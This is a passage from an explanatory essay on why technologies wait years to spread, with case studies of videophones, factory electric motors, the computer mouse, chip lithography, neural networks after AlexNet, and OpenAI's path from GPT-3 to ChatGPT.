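The evidence that technologies have recently begun to spread much faster is much weaker. Fink and colleagues report that lags fell by about 0.9% for each later year of invention before 1990, and by 5.7% after 1990. But the only technologies in their data from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of mobile network, and each could build on the one before. Their lags are measured from commercial launch, while those for solar power and electric cars are measured from an early cell or prototype. The mobile figures also count everyone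 who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, by the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO, nevertheless compares 4G's two years directly with more than a century for steamships, although the two figures don't measure the same thing.

According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. The report attributes this speed to digital infrastructure that was already in place. Technologies without that advantage still face long waits. Clean energy technologies have typically taken decades to reach 1% of their market, and genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval.

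### How long is too long?

Technologies of the past few decades have commonly taken 10 to 15 years to go from research to a first product, and 20 to 30 years in total to reach a large market. For those that need new infrastructure, or have to become far cheaper before anyone wants them, 40 or 50 years is not unusual. Before 1950, technologies normally took 50 years after their invention to reach an average country. All these figures come from technologies that eventually spread, so they don't show how likely a waiting technology is to spread at all.

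By this standard, AI agents had a short wait. Less than three years passed between AutoGPT and OpenClaw, which doesn't suggest that anything was holding agents back. Self-steering cars have waited much longer, over 30 years since the minivan crossed the United States, but that is still within the usual range for a machine that had to become safe as well as capable. The disc brake's 80-year wait is long enough to need an explanation.

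## What did the videophone, the electric motor and the mouse wait for?

To learn what people were waiting for, it helps to follow a single technology from its first demonstration to common use and see what changed in between. The length of the wait alone doesn't show this. Video calls took more than 90 years to become routine, electric motors took about 35 to drive half of American factory machinery, and the computer mouse took about 30 to become common. Popular accounts credit the lockdowns of 2020 with the spread of video calls and Windows 95 with the spread of the mouse, but the electric motor has no such famous event.

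### The videophone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, demonstrated a videophone in 1927 with a call from its president in New York to Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, in Washington. In 1964 it opened public video booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, or about $135 to $230 in 2021 money, according to Science News' *Videocalling needed more than a pandemic to finally take off*. Only about 70 people used the booths in the first six months, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*, and AT&T had removed them by 1968.

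In 1970 AT&T began installing videophones called Picturephones on customers' premises in Pittsburgh. Each needed three pairs of wires, where an ordinary telephone needed one, plus an amplifier every mile, and couldn't be used for long-distance calls. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, the company predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. Pittsburgh had 32 sets in 1972 and only five subscribers in July 1974, by which time high costs had driven business customers away, according to BizTech (2017). Chicago, the only other city with the service, reached its peak of 453 sets in 1973.

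Network effects are a common explanation for this failure. Each customer who left made the service worse for the rest, because 32 sets make 496 possible pairs of callers and five sets make only ten. Wymbs and Schnaars (2004) argue in *On the persistence of lackluster demand* that the videophone never gained a critical mass of users.

AT&T's next phone for the home gives some reason to doubt that this was the main obstacle. The VideoPhone 2500, released in 1992, worked on an ordinary telephone line, and customers typically bought it in pairs, according to KVIA. Grandparents with one phone could call grandchildren with the other, even if nobody else owned one. But AT&T sold fewer than 20,000 phones in the first five months, cut the price from $1,499 to $999.99 the next year, and gave up by 1995. A pair cost about $3,000 at launch, and the video ran at ten frames a second, a third of the rate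 of a Zoom call. Price and quality seem to have been enough to put people off, regardless of how many others owned one.

Some people also disliked the idea of being on camera. In 1969 a vice-president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, expected callers to worry about how they looked. Wymbs and Schnaars cite an informal survey in which some people would have paid extra to stay off camera at home.

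This dislike mattered less at work, at least in one investment bank that offered its staff free video calling in the early 2000s. Tucker (2011), in *Network Stability, Network Externalities and Technology Adoption*, studied the bank's call records from January 2001 to August 2004. In that time, 1,294 employees took up the system and completed more than a million calls to each other, while 824 did not take it up. Some joined partly because the system also showed television. Even so, most employees were willing to appear on camera once they had good equipment, free calls and colleagues to talk to.

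Outside such firms, the obstacles shrank gradually. A video system for a conference room cost $30,000 in the early 1990s and $5,000 in 2001, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Need to travel?*. The share of American adults with a high-speed internet connection rose from 3% in 2000 to 73% in 2019. Free software such as Skype and FaceTime removed the charge for each call, and phones and laptops came with cameras, so people no longer had to buy a special device.

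By 2019 Skype claimed 300 million users, although they typically used it only now and then, for example for international calls. So occasional video calling, mostly with friends and family, had become common before the pandemic. That took a long trend and several complements, especially broadband, but no identifiable trigger.

Daily video meetings, by contrast, took off within months. Zoom reported about 10 million participants a day in December 2019, 200 million in March 2020 and 300 million in April. Critics dispute how the company counts participants, but the counting method is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold rise in four months. The technology did not improve nearly that fast, but stay-at-home orders had suddenly removed the main alternative, meeting in person.

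Andrew Meade McGee, a historian at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News that a product needs "capacity and circumstance", which is close to a trend and a trigger. Capacity means that the technology is easy to use and affordable. The circumstance for video calling was the lockdowns, which explain when it took off but not why Zoom did better than the much better-known Skype. Science News attributes Zoom's success to its ease of use, its early links with universities and its offer of unlimited free minutes to schools.

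### An earlier shock to travel

The attacks of 11 September 2001 offer a rough test of what a similar shock could do earlier in the trend, because they made many people unable or unwilling to fly.

Use of one provider's conferencing services rose 25 to 30% on the day of the attacks, according to eWeek's *Videoconferencing*. An executive there recalled that the 1991 Gulf War had also increased videoconferencing, and expected use of the company's services to more than double in the coming weeks. Corporate travel managers were less sure that the change would last. One, quoted in Business Travel News' *Cos. Assess Remote Conferencing*, expected travel to recover eventually, though perhaps not to its old level.

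The rise continued after the first weeks. In a survey of more than 700 business travellers a year later, use of videoconferencing was up by 24.5% and use of web conferencing by 61.5%, according to Glenn Kinsey's *Conferencing technology use up since '9/11'* (2002). These figures probably overstate the effect of the attacks. The survey's sponsor, Polycom, sold videoconferencing equipment. It had told Business Travel News that use was already growing in early 2001, as companies cut their meeting budgets, so part of the increase would have happened anyway.

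What happened after 2002 is less clear. MIT Technology Review's *Can You See Me Now?* (2004) opens by saying that "you don't hear much about videoconferencing any more", and attributes this to decades of unfulfilled promises. That suggests the excitement had faded, but use could still have been growing. The common story that the attacks raised use only briefly is therefore unproven, though there is better evidence that they raised it only a little.

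The bank in Tucker's study had to evacuate an office near the World Trade Center. It moved its New York staff and reorganised their teams, while teams in comparable cities stayed as they were. New York employees who already had video calling began to call more new people than their counterparts elsewhere, but they didn't call more people in total. Those who didn't yet have it became less inclined to adopt it, but paid more attention to how many others had. This stronger network effect almost offset their reluctance, so the upheaval slightly reduced adoption in New York compared with the other cities.

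Tucker's result is a warning that a shock can discourage adoption as well as encourage it. People whose jobs are uncertain may not want to give up their computers while a technician installs something. But the comparison reveals little about the effect of reduced travel, because staff in the other cities probably flew less too, and comparing offices would miss any increase in adoption that they all shared.

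A rise of a quarter after 2001 and a thirtyfold rise in 2020 fit the model. But the shock was also stronger in 2020, when many people could not meet colleagues in the office as they still could in late 2001. Comparing the two dates therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the trend.

A better argument is that lockdowns in 2001 would have left most people with only the telephone and email. Hardly any American homes had a connection fast enough for good video, and large companies' videoconferencing systems were in conference rooms, which would have been empty. The trend was therefore necessary for what happened in 2020, but it is hard to see why daily use would have multiplied that spring without the lockdowns.

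### The electric motor

"The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, made factory electrification a standard example of slow adoption. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, light bulbs were available by 1879 and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. David wanted to persuade economists that computers might be going through a similar delay.

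Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. The figures below come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, with the shares calculated from their totals for American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Motors as a share of factory horsepower | Share of motor horsepower running on purchased electricity |
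|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.5 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 1.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 8.4 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 55% | 57% |
| 1925 | 25.1 | 73% | 60% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 82% | 64% |

Devine counts total horsepower slightly differently and gets 53% for 1919 and 78% for 1929, but the pattern is the same. Between 1904 and 1925 the share grew by about three percentage points a year, and that rate never changed much. If a lasting event had set off adoption, the share should have jumped, or at least clearly changed pace. Growth was fastest between 1914 and 1919, when the share rose by 2.5 points more than in the previous five years. That is less than a normal year's growth, so even if a single event caused all of the extra growth, it brought electrification forward by less than a year.

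The slow start had a good economic reason. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and the shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use. At first, owners who bought a motor replaced the engine with it and kept the shafts and belts. From the 1890s, some used "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. The last step was "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

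Energy savings alone gave owners little reason to switch quickly to electric drive. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, according to Devine, but fuel was usually only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of the total. For a large plant in 1891, a steam engine was usually cheaper to run than electric motors. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*, concludes that where steam was already established, electric drive had a chance only if it could do something steam could not easily do.

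With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and materials travelled a shorter distance. They could also put cranes and skylights where the shafts had been, and extend one department without stopping the others. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from enthusiasts speaking at technical meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller. But even a 5% gain would have been worth several times the saving in coal.

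To get this gain, owners needed a new layout and often a new building. They also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as for group drive, because each motor had to handle the heaviest load on its own machine. And they needed machines made for motors, which toolmakers were slow to supply. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

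The cost of this depended on the age of the factory. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to owners whose plants, designed for steam or water power, were still serviceable. A firm putting up a new building anyway could design it around electricity. Factories reached their thresholds at different times because they wore out or expanded at different times, which helps explain why the national share rose so steadily.

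Productivity growth did rise suddenly. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Something might have triggered the redesign of factories, even if the adoption of motors needed no trigger.

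Cheaper electricity may have helped the electric motor spread, but it is better described as a trend than a trigger. The prices that utilities charged fell substantially in real terms after 1914–1917, and factories went from making most of the electricity for their motors to buying most of it. The fall in price came from many gradual changes, including larger turbines, longer transmission lines and mergers between small utilities.

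The end of mass immigration was more like an event. More than a million Europeans a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war cut off the flow, and new laws in the 1920s kept it low. After 1920, industrial wages relative to general prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so factory owners had more reason to save labour. The laws came too late to explain the spread of electric motors, which already supplied more than half of factory power in 1919, but they could have encouraged owners to reorganise their factories.

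Britain offers a rough check on these explanations. Its wages also jumped between 1913 and 1924, but its manufacturing productivity sped up much less than America's, so higher wages can't have been enough on their own. Britain got cheap mains power later than America, building most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster between 1929 and 1937 than between 1924 and 1929. That timing fits cheap electricity better than wages as an explanation, although the two economies differed in many other ways. David and Wright reject a single cause and attribute the American surge to two largely independent developments that came together, one in technology and one in the labour market, helped by high investment in the 1920s.

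### The mouse

Doug Engelbart and William English built the first mouse at the Stanford Research Institute in 1964, and Engelbart showed it to the public in 1968. By the early 1970s, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto were using mice with their experimental Alto computers. According to Buxton, few other people knew about the mouse until Steve Jobs unveiled the Apple Macintosh in 1984, and Microsoft's Windows 95 made it mainstream.

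The computer, rather than the mouse, was probably always the expensive part. In 1970 Buxton used a mouse to compose a film soundtrack on a computer about the size of nine refrigerators. Nobody would have such a machine at home, so even a free mouse would have made no difference. The mouse also needed software with something on the screen to point at, and people who typed commands did not need one. It could not spread until computers that could display such software were cheap enough for ordinary buyers.

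The Macintosh brought all of these together in one product and made the mouse famous, but another 11 years passed before Windows 95. This suggests that the mouse needed more than a good demonstration or a single well-designed product. One plausible explanation is that only Apple's customers could use the Macintosh's software, while Windows ran on computers from many manufacturers, including those that most offices already bought.

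The case for Windows 95 as a trigger is weaker than it looks. Earlier versions of Windows also used a mouse, so many people already had one by 1995. If buyers got a mouse whenever they replaced an old computer, its use would have spread at the pace of those replacements, and the launch would have come when mouse users were already close to a majority. Yearly mouse sales before and after August 1995 could settle this. A sharp rise would support the claim that Windows 95 was a trigger, while steady growth would suggest that it got the credit because it was the version everyone remembers.

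Software and the price of the computer have much more support than the other two usual explanations, the price of the mouse and the effect of any single product.

### Ten ways to print a chip

The motor and the mouse both depended on complements, but it is easy to find a missing complement in a case chosen because it was slow. A fairer test compares fast and slow technologies in the same industry. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor studied ten technologies, introduced over about 40 years, for semiconductor lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. All ten served the same purpose in the same industry, so differences between customers are less likely to explain why some spread quickly and others slowly or not at all.

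Every new technology performed better than the one it was meant to replace, as Kapoor explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, but some failed to reach mainstream use. Performance explained only a very small part of the differences in timing. The timing depended more on whether the new technology's complements were ready and how much the old technology could still improve.

One of the new lithography technologies performed three or four times better than the old one, but something else its users needed was not good enough to take advantage of it. Kapoor compares this unready complement to poor film in an excellent camera. If a new camera could take pictures three times as good, but the available film captured only a third of that quality, buyers would gain nothing by switching. With better film, they would gain from switching even if the camera hadn't changed.

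A new technology takes longer to catch up with an old one that is also improving. Suppose the old technology is currently worth 10 units more to its users overall, and the new one gains 3 units a year. If the old one doesn't improve, the new one catches up in a little over three years. If the old one gains 2 units a year, catching up takes ten years. If it also gains 3, the new one never catches up. Kapoor's example is petrol cars. Better engines and fuels gave them a mileage that few people had expected 10 or 15 years earlier.

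In their published roadmaps, people in the industry expected new technologies to reach the mainstream in three to five years. According to Kapoor, the technologies usually took twice as long, and many never got there. The forecasters were experts with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, so they probably didn't get the timing wrong through ignorance of the technology. They may have judged the technology itself correctly but paid too little attention to everything around it.

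The study is stronger than a single case history, but it covers only ten technologies, all from one unusual industry. Adner and Kapoor also developed their explanation during almost two years of fieldwork in that same industry, with about 30 interviews. Experts who know that a technology arrived late can easily think of a complement that was late too. A harder test would be to rate the complements of new technologies before anyone knows the outcome. Kapoor planned to try something similar with forecasts for the car industry.

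The lithography study also suggests why electric motors spread before factories were ready for unit drive. Kapoor notes that hybrid cars gained market share much faster than fully electric ones because drivers didn't need charging stations. Group drive similarly let factory owners use electricity with the machines and many of the belts they already had. This made electricity easier to adopt, but probably also made the full redesign less urgent. A General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes in 1926.

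Videophones competed with the ordinary telephone and later with texting. Neither required a camera or a tidy room, and both kept getting cheaper or more convenient while AT&T was trying to sell videophones.

### Which cases need a trigger?

| Case | First shown or used | Common use | Supposed trigger | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional video calls | 1927 | 2010s | None | A trend, including the spread of broadband |
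| Daily video meetings | 1927 | 2020 | Lockdowns | A trend and a trigger |
| Electric motors in factories | 1883 | About 1919 | Cheaper mains power, or the end of mass immigration | A trend, slowed by the need to redesign factories |
| Mouse | 1964 | By about 1995 | Macintosh or Windows 95 | Affordable computers with suitable software; trigger unproven |
| Lithography technologies | Various dates | Various dates, or never | None | Complements and the improvement of the old technology |

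Only daily video meetings clearly support the full model. A trend alone explains occasional video calls, provided that it includes better connections as well as better videophones. Explaining the motor, the mouse and the lithography technologies requires a third factor, the complement, and explaining lithography also requires the progress of the rival technology.

The simpler model still holds if these complements count as part of the trend, as smartphones do for ride-hailing. But an observer can then no longer measure the trend by looking at the technology alone. Someone who tracked only the quality of mice after 1968, or of electric motors after 1885, would have had little idea when either would become common.

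## Why did neural networks take off in 2012 and not earlier?

In 1986 three researchers popularised a practical way to train neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's AI. Neural networks took off only after 2012, when one called AlexNet won a contest in recognising photographs by a wide margin. A year later most of the contestants were using them. The usual explanation fits the trends-and-triggers model, with growing computing power and data as the trend and AlexNet as the trigger. The adopters were mostly researchers, who could switch quickly once they were convinced because they didn't need to put up a new building, as factory owners often did.

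### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple formulas, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and its last layer gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them slightly after each example to make the right answer more probable.

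It is hard to know which way to adjust a weight in the middle of the network, because it affects the output only through the layers after it. Backpropagation, the method from 1986, solves this by working backwards from the output. Take a network with one neuron in each of two layers. The first multiplies the input x by a weight a, and the second multiplies the result by a weight b, so the output is

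y = b·a·x

If the input x is 2 and the weights a and b are 3 and 0.5, the first neuron produces 2 × 3 = 6 and the output is 6 × 0.5 = 3. Suppose the right answer is 4, so the output should rise. Raising a by 1 raises the first neuron's result by x, which is 2, and each unit of that result raises the output by b, which is 0.5. So raising a by 1 raises the output by 2 × 0.5 = 1, while raising b by 1 raises it by 6. Training therefore increases both weights a little, and b more than a. In a large network, repeating this multiplication layer by layer gives the effect of every weight in one backward pass. Testing AlexNet's 60 million weights one at a time would take a separate run for each.

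The multiplication can also make a weight's effect very small. If every layer halves the effect, a weight nine layers from the output has only about 0.002 of its original effect, and training barely changes the weight. This is partly why many researchers believed that backpropagation could not train deep networks, which have many layers. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such networks just needed more training time in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. Finding out could take months on an ordinary computer.

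### The missing parts

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in a 1986 paper, though others had discovered it earlier. In 1989 Yann LeCun, at Bell Labs, used it to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights to every part of an image. A set that detects an edge in one corner can therefore detect an edge anywhere, and the network has far fewer weights to learn.

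By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to process cheques. At one point the networks read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz that Understanding AI quotes. But researchers had little success with larger and more complex images, and many moved on to other methods.

Earlier researchers lacked, among other things, a fast enough chip. Nvidia made graphics chips for video games, with many small processors that draw different parts of the screen at the same time. This design suits neural networks because training consists of a huge number of similar multiplications. Researchers had run networks on graphics chips by 2006, but they had to rewrite every calculation as a set of drawing operations. In 2007 Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, which let them write more ordinary programs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,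 hoped for customers in fields like weather simulation and oil exploration, and was not thinking of neural networks in particular.

Researchers also lacked labelled pictures. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet, a collection that grew to 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Li's team calculated that selecting and labelling them with student help would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, and the team published ImageNet in 2009. AlexNet combined ImageNet with other existing parts, which is how most inventions arise in Arthur's account.

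### The contest

From 2010 Li's team ran a yearly contest with about 1.4 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses about a picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives these results:

| Year | Teams, in all tasks | Winner's top-5 error | Winner's method |
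|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | Support vector machine |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | Support vector machine |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | Neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | Neural network |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Neural network |

A support vector machine sorts items by finding the best boundary between categories. For the 2010 and 2011 contests, engineers had to decide in advance which features of a picture the program would measure, such as patterns of edges. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built at the University of Toronto, instead learned its features from the raw colour values of the pixels.

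AlexNet won the 2012 contest by about ten percentage points. Its error was 16.4% when trained only on the contest's pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% is a less fair comparison because it relied on extra training pictures from outside the contest. The runner-up, the best of the older methods that year, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. As in lithography, a new technology can more easily overtake an old one that has stopped improving.

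AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks. In 1998 LeCun described one with seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold to gamers. They also used a new technique called dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

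In 2013 more teams entered than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. At least four of these teams listed the AlexNet paper as a key reference, so they were probably copying it to some extent. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks.

Companies noticed too. Hinton and the two students set up a company so that a large technology firm could hire them by buying it. Within months, Google bought it for $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person. One purchase is little evidence about hiring in general, but it shows how valuable these skills had become to Google.

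### Did AlexNet cause the switch?

In computer vision, the timing suggests that the 2012 contest result triggered the switch to neural networks. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, one team did in 2012, and most did in 2013. The gradual growth in data and computing power can't easily explain such a sudden change, because every team already had access to the pictures and the chips in 2011. LeCun, Hinton and their colleague Yoshua Bengio later wrote that most vision researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. They had an interest in telling the story that way, but Li, who was not a neural network researcher, also recalls that most people saw them as a "dusty artifact".

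Speech recognition switched to neural networks earlier. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network on human speech, and he was surprised by how good the results were. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) find in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that leading speech laboratories came to expect major advances from deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. AlexNet didn't win until September 2012, so it can't have caused this. They also note that researchers had trained a network with 100 million weights on graphics chips by 2009. For these reasons, they date the start of the deep learning era to about 2010.

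Deep networks had also won image contests before AlexNet. In March 2010 Cireşan and colleagues set a record for reading handwritten digits with plain backpropagation and a graphics card. Their best network trained for almost five days on the card. An ordinary processor, about 40 times slower, would have needed over six months. In 2011 the same group won a contest in recognising traffic signs. The winning program made half as many errors as people did and a sixth as many as the best method without a neural network, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), written by a member of the group.

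Records of computing power do not settle when neural networks took off. Sevilla and colleagues found that the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, with no visible jump at the transition. But their main analysis includes only seven systems from 2010 and 2011, too few to tell whether growth sped up in 2010 or in 2012. Their data also show how much computing power the leading systems used, rather than how many researchers had taken up neural networks.

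The earlier victories changed surprisingly little. Dotan and Milli (2019) report in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that the Lugano group won four computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012. Dotan and Milli attribute ImageNet's greater influence partly to its size. The best-established earlier contest of this kind, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010. A researcher could dismiss digits and traffic signs as special cases, but success with ImageNet's thousand kinds of object suggested that networks would work on many other problems.

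Dotan and Milli also argue that ImageNet favoured neural networks, which do best with plenty of data and computing power, while other methods can often do better with less. By accepting ImageNet as the measure of progress, the field also accepted those conditions. This may help explain why the field changed so completely, but it can't be the whole reason AlexNet won. Support vector machines had won twice under the same conditions, and one team in 2011 trained its support vector machine on a graphics chip.

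The trend seems to have reached the threshold for different uses at different times, much as in David's "moving equilibrium", and this process began before AlexNet. Networks were good enough for cheques in the 1990s, for speech between about 2009 and 2012, for traffic signs by 2011 and for photographs by 2012 at the latest.

AlexNet changed the minds of vision researchers, many of whom had been wrong about neural networks for a year or more. *Academic competitions* (2023) similarly calls the contest itself a "catalyst" and test bed for deep learning rather than the source of the technical advances. AlexNet therefore worked mainly as news, which triggered the switch to neural networks in computer vision but, in AI as a whole, made a change already under way much more visible.

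### The hardware lottery

Neural networks might also owe their success to luck. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware can also delay progress by making a good idea look like a failure. For two decades, researchers judged deep networks largely by how they performed on processors poorly suited to training them, until they began using graphics chips that had been developed for video games.

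The evidence is much stronger for one of Hooker's two claims, that unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks. This claim is hard to dispute, since the Lugano group broke the digit record in 2010 with an old algorithm and a new graphics card. The group concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

It is much less certain that neural networks beat their rivals because of the hardware. Nobody knows how well other methods would have done on chips that suited them, and Hooker admits that this counterfactual is hard to model. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) makes a narrower case about backpropagation. Today's AI chips are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers. Learning rules that resemble the brain's more closely tend to use sparse signals that arrive at irregular times, so they make poorer use of these chips. Backpropagation may therefore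 look better against those rules than it would on other hardware.

One objection is that hardware is not simply a matter of luck, because researchers can influence its design, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out. They can write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. This was clearly possible after 2012, when Nvidia began to advertise chips for training deep networks, but it was much harder before. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused. The objection is therefore weaker for ideas that have not yet succeeded, because researchers have the most influence over hardware after their idea has succeeded.

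### How much earlier could it have happened?

The Lugano group's figures allow a rough estimate of when there was enough computing power. According to Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, a good desktop computer in 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one from 1991, and a graphics card could be 50 to 100 times faster again. If desktop computers improved at a steady rate over those 20 years, this is how long they would have needed to match one day's work by a graphics card in 2011:

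| Year of the desktop computer | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 8,000 to 16,000 years |
| 2001 | 34 to 67 years |
| 2006 | 2 to 4 years |
| 2011 | 50 to 100 days |

Training AlexNet was therefore not feasible in the 1990s, even with the right design and enough pictures. A laboratory could have linked many computers, but delays in passing data between them made this a poor way to train neural networks at the time.

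Based on the same figures, without the luck of having graphics chips, researchers might have had to wait until about 2019 for an ordinary computer to match AlexNet's hardware. Desktop computers were doubling in speed about every 15 months, so they would have taken another seven or eight years to become 50 to 100 times faster. This estimate assumes that desktop computers kept improving at the same pace and that nobody built another kind of chip that suited neural networks.

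With graphics chips, the result could have come a little earlier than it did. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Lugano group was already using the GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, in January 2011. So a team could have entered a similar network in the 2011 contest. The group's program had run two to three times slower on an earlier card, the GTX 285, so a week of training would have taken two or three weeks. The older cards also had less memory, so a team might have needed more of them or a smaller network. Despite these inconveniences, a serious entry in 2010 looks feasible.

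A neural network entered in the 2010 ImageNet competition would probably have been worse than AlexNet, not least because nobody had yet published dropout, but it could still have won. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, so a network that made 50% more errors than AlexNet would have beaten it by more than three percentage points.

For neural networks to take off before 2010, the data would have had to be available sooner. Mechanical Turk opened in about 2005, and labelling ImageNet took two years, so a team that started immediately could have had the labelled pictures by 2007 or 2008, when CUDA also became available. A network like AlexNet was therefore just about conceivable in 2008, but the team would have had to believe in both huge collections of pictures and deep networks when most researchers believed in neither.

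Neural networks could realistically have taken off one or two years earlier. A lack of suitable chips and images can explain roughly the first 24 years of the wait after 1986, but not the last two. Eleven teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2010 and four in 2011, and none tried a deep network.

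## Why did chatbots spread in late 2022 when the language models were older?

ChatGPT persuaded the general public ten years after AlexNet persuaded researchers, and it too was built on technology that specialists already knew. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds a written conversation. It runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had been offering customers a powerful language model called GPT-3 since June 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, or parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

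In the almost two and a half years between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the models improved, and OpenAI kept most people from using them for the first half of that time. The usual explanation for the delay, that GPT-3 was already good enough and only lacked a friendly way to use it, leaves out both facts. If that explanation were right, the launch of ChatGPT would be a trigger that could have come much earlier.

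### From a waiting list to a website

In 2020, people had to request access to GPT-3. OpenAI offered it through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) said it started with a private test because it could not foresee all the ways people might misuse the model. Customers also needed approval to launch a product that used GPT-3. OpenAI considered a product especially easy to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. A general chatbot does that, so a customer who thought of ChatGPT in 2020 would probably have had trouble getting approval.

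OpenAI began charging in October 2020. The technology news site TNW reported that users could have 100,000 free tokens to use within three months. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100,000 of them make about 150 pages. After that, the cheapest plan cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens, a price TNW expected to be too high for most hobbyists.

In November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API in supported countries, saying that better safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). Customers could also use the models without programming, by typing into a web page called the Playground. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the API's default.

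| Date | Model | Who could use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepted | Free during the test |
| October 2020 | GPT-3 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepted | $100 a month after a free trial |
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | Developers in supported countries | About 6 cents per 1,000 tokens |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Developers in supported countries | About 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, then 2 cents from September |
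| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone who opened an account in a supported country | Free |

Many developers used GPT-3 in the meantime. OpenAI (2020) reported receiving tens of thousands of applications for access by September 2020. By March 2021, according to VentureBeat, tens of thousands of developers were using the model in more than 300 apps, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. But many people who used those apps may never have heard of GPT-3.

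### How OpenAI taught GPT-3 to follow instructions

GPT-3 was trained to continue text from the internet, not to follow instructions. If a user typed a question, GPT-3 might answer it, or it might add more questions, as a web page could. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this.

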